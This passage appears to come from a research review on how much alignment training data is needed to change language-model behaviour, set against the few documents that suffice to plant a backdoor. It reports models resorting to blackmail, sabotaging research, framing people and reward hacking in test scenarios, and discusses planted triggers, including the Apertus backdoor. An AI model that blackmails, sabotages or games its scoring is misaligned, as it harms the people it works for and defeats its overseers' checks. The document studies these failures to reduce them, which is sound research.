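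With more than 300 million tokens of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from over 60% to 25%. It was still falling at 350 million, the largest amount the researchers tried. The smaller sets were not random samples of the larger ones, but the researchers expect this had no noticeable effect.

This looks more like the gradual shift in planted preferences than the sudden appearance of a backdoor. If conduct keeps improving as the amount of alignment data grows, the number of documents that is enough depends on how low a failure rate the developer wants.

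Just 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that follow the constitution also significantly reduced misaligned behaviour, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. Those 14 million tokens are still 33 times the text in 250 poisoned documents. Adding another set of about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the larger collection cut the remaining misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

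In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations instead of documents. They measured how often it resorted to blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests that tempted it to do so.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | About 30 million | 15% |
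| Similar examples with explicit ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data resembled the tests least, because the user, not the AI system, faced the dilemma. It still matched the results of a dataset 28 times its size, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

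The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The researchers produced the advice data by having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, close to the original model's 22%. As with Tice and colleagues' fiction, the kind of text can matter more than the amount, so a minimum number of tokens is of little use without a description of the documents.

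The 3 million tokens are also a poor estimate of how much data pretraining would need, because Claude Sonnet 4 was a fully trained assistant that already resisted temptation in 78% of these tests. Like the 140 or so good examples that restored GPT-4o's earlier behavior, the advice may have worked mainly by extending something the model had already learned.

The evidence about amount is less direct for pretraining-style runs. Tice and colleagues tested their models every 2,000 steps during midtraining and found that misalignment usually reached its final level fairly early. They take this as some evidence that much less data would have been enough. But by the first test, the models had trained on about 84 million synthetic tokens in midtraining, so the experiment can't show whether a few hundred thousand would be enough.

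Minder and colleagues' results suggest that instilling broad values takes more data. Their smaller models, which saw roughly half a billion tokens of reflections, ranked values in the same order as models that had seen none. Keeping only the reflections for harmful pages, or only those for ordinary pages, removed about half of them and weakened both constitution scores and jailbreak resistance. Neither comparison isolates the amount of data, because the first also changes model size and the second also changes the variety of pages.

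Their test with articles removed from post-training gives a hint about how much data individual values need. The only article that the early model never cited in that test had appeared very rarely in the pretraining reflections. Perhaps the model had seen too few examples to learn it, though one article is weak evidence.

### The same amount with little effect

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on documents about misaligned AI and gave a third copy neither kind. They then post-trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety data.

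On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice scenarios, the three models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On most chat tests, the models trained on documents about good AI and bad AI performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. In tasks that required actions, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

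OpenAI's researchers suggest that 340 million tokens may be too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. The amount probably isn't the whole explanation, since Kutasov and colleagues more than halved blackmail with a similar quantity. Their documents discussed what Claude should value and why, while OpenAI's mostly described an AI system making one choice.

The post-training differed too. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with chat data and, in one experiment, with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The advantage from the documents lasted through that training, and the model's behavior improved further. OpenAI left out safety data to isolate the effect of the documents. If alignment documents mainly help a model learn more from later safety training, OpenAI's experiment omitted the stage where the benefit would have appeared. This explanation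 would fit Minder and colleagues' finding that values from early reflections need matching post-training to surface, but nobody has tested it by training models on the same documents and then giving them different post-training, with and without safety data.

### Which kinds of conduct might be cheap?

Rules that apply only under a stated condition are the most similar to backdoors, so they are the best candidates for teaching with a small dataset. A developer could put an invented marker in the alignment documents and then in every real conversation, so that the condition is always met. Nothing else in the corpus would contradict what the model learned about the marker.

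Minder and colleagues came close to this with the marker that introduces each reflection. Using the same marker in post-training had only a small effect, but matching the style and content of the answers mattered much more. When they removed the marker at test time, jailbreak resistance broke down in all their models, though scores on values barely changed. Good conduct that depended on a marker would have the same weakness, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the marker.

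Narrow habits may also take little data to train. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly against a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, is sensible, but the improvement may not carry over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

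Pretraining-style documents seem particularly good at teaching a model facts about the assistant, though a model can learn facts about itself without behaving differently. Kutasov and colleagues converted documents about the constitution into conversations containing the same information, and models trained on the documents recalled that information better than models trained on the conversations.

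*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example involving reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Models that learn to do this can become misaligned more broadly. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour, hoping that it could then learn to hack without the broader misalignment. The model defended this belief in debates and under hostile questioning, and judged its own hacks more favourably, but the belief did not prevent the broader misalignment. Giving the model a similar message in its instructions during training largely prevented it.

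Small datasets are least likely to be enough for teaching broad values, because these have to guide a model in situations that no document describes. Even Tice and colleagues' billions of tokens had little effect on standard measures of general personality, such as agreeableness. The models differed on some darker traits, including psychopathy, but post-training removed most of those differences.

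The advice data is the best evidence against this, because it improved conduct well beyond the situations it covered. But it consisted of conversations, and another experiment also suggests that conversations contribute more to this kind of generalization than documents do. The Alignment Forum post *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Google's Gemini 3 Flash on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, and then on chats in which it shows them. The researchers credit the chats with making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations. A small amount of data may therefore be more likely to instill broad values in post-training than in pretraining.

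Another reason to doubt that a few documents would be enough is that later training or attackers could undo their effect. Tice and colleagues report that the effect of their documents lasted through harmless fine-tuning but did not protect models from emergent misalignment. This objection applies to large datasets as well as small ones. If billions of tokens don't provide that protection, the problem may be what this kind of document can teach, and adding more might not help.

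Using less alignment data would have practical advantages. Tice and colleagues' model with documents throughout training scored about 4 percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests, and the two models that received a tenth as much text scored about 2 points lower. These are single runs, so part of the difference may be chance. Smaller sets would also leave time to write and check each document more carefully, which seems worthwhile given how much the rewriting step improved the advice data.

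### Harmless backdoors as test markers

Most of these questions concern models larger than academic researchers can afford to train. Zhang and colleagues propose a way around this, which is for developers to plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs. They credit the idea to the technical report on Google's PaLM 2 model and to a later survey of open problems in AI safety. Other researchers developing detection methods would also have known backdoors to look for.

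The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, tried a version of this by including 50 invented conversations in the pretraining data, each of them twice (*Apertus*, 2025). In each conversation, a user asks a question in English with a trigger and the assistant answers in German. The developers kept the number of conversations very low to avoid side effects and chose a behaviour that later training could easily overwrite. They also published the conversations so that others could study them.

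One hundred appearances is a hard test, since 100 documents were too few to create the gibberish backdoor in any model that Souly and colleagues trained. If the Apertus backdoor failed, we would still know little about whether 250 or 1,000 documents would work at the same scale. A developer could learn more by planting several backdoors in the same run, each with its own trigger and a different number of documents, from about 100 to 10,000. The lowest number that worked would be an estimate of the threshold in a full-sized model.

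The same method could include behaviours without a trigger. For example, a developer could plant one harmless habit in answers about cooking and another in answers about astronomy, with a different number of documents for each. Each habit would then compete with ordinary text on its subject, as alignment data does. Some subjects have more ordinary text than others, so the developer would need to count that text or swap the habits between subjects in a later run.

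### An experiment to find the minimum

A set of small training runs could separate the effect of the number of documents from the effect of their timing, which a single large run can't do. Researchers would choose a harmless habit, such as giving every measurement in both metric and imperial units, and write documents that show it across many subjects. They would make two versions of these documents, identical except that one included an invented trigger.

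They would then train models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, varying three things:

- **Number of documents:** 250, 2,500, 25,000 or 250,000. At the average length Souly and colleagues used, this covers 420,000 to 420 million tokens, which nearly reaches the amount Tice and colleagues added in midtraining.
- **Insertion point:** the first tenth of training, a tenth in the middle, the last tenth, or the whole run.
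- **Trigger:** present or absent.

These make 32 combinations. Three runs of each, plus three control runs without planted documents, bring the total to 99. To test whether the required number of planted documents stays constant as the corpus grows, the researchers would also need to repeat the whole-run conditions with half and twice as much ordinary text.

Tice and colleagues report that each of their runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Scaled down by model size and amount of text, that gives roughly 530 GPU-hours for each of the 99 runs and about 88,000 for everything, which equals between four and five of Tice and colleagues' runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten unrelated experiments into one training run, so the same models could probably also be taught a second, broader habit. Stating how confident an answer is, and why, would be suitable because it applies to almost any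 subject.

Documents confined to a tenth of the run are ten times as dense as the same number spread throughout it, which complicated the earlier timing comparisons. Multiplying the count by ten at each level helps, because 2,500 documents in one tenth have the same density as 25,000 across the whole run. The researchers could therefore compare placements both at equal counts and at equal densities. Placement also matters when interpreting positive results. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which added documents about compassion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after pretraining, notes that adding them so late could either exaggerate their effect or understate what they would achieve throughout pretraining.

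The researchers would test each model at the end of pretraining and again after giving them all the same post-training. The first test would have to use text continuation, because base models can't yet handle a chat format. The tests should also cover subjects that the planted documents never mention.

If the habit appeared after about the same number of documents with and without the trigger, and that number didn't change as the amount of ordinary text grew, the comparison between backdoors and alignment data would be much better supported. If the habit needed more documents without the trigger, and still more in a larger corpus, the likely reason would be competition from ordinary text. If the habit appeared in the base model but not in the finished assistant, that would suggest post-training was the main obstacle.

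Even if the models learned a habit about units, the tests would not show whether they would keep it under pressure, because no goal or reward in the tests would favour dropping it. The researchers could partly address this by fine-tuning the finished models on answers without the habit and counting how many it took to remove it. They would still have to run something like the blackmail tests to find out whether a small set of documents can keep a model behaving well when bad conduct would help it complete its task.
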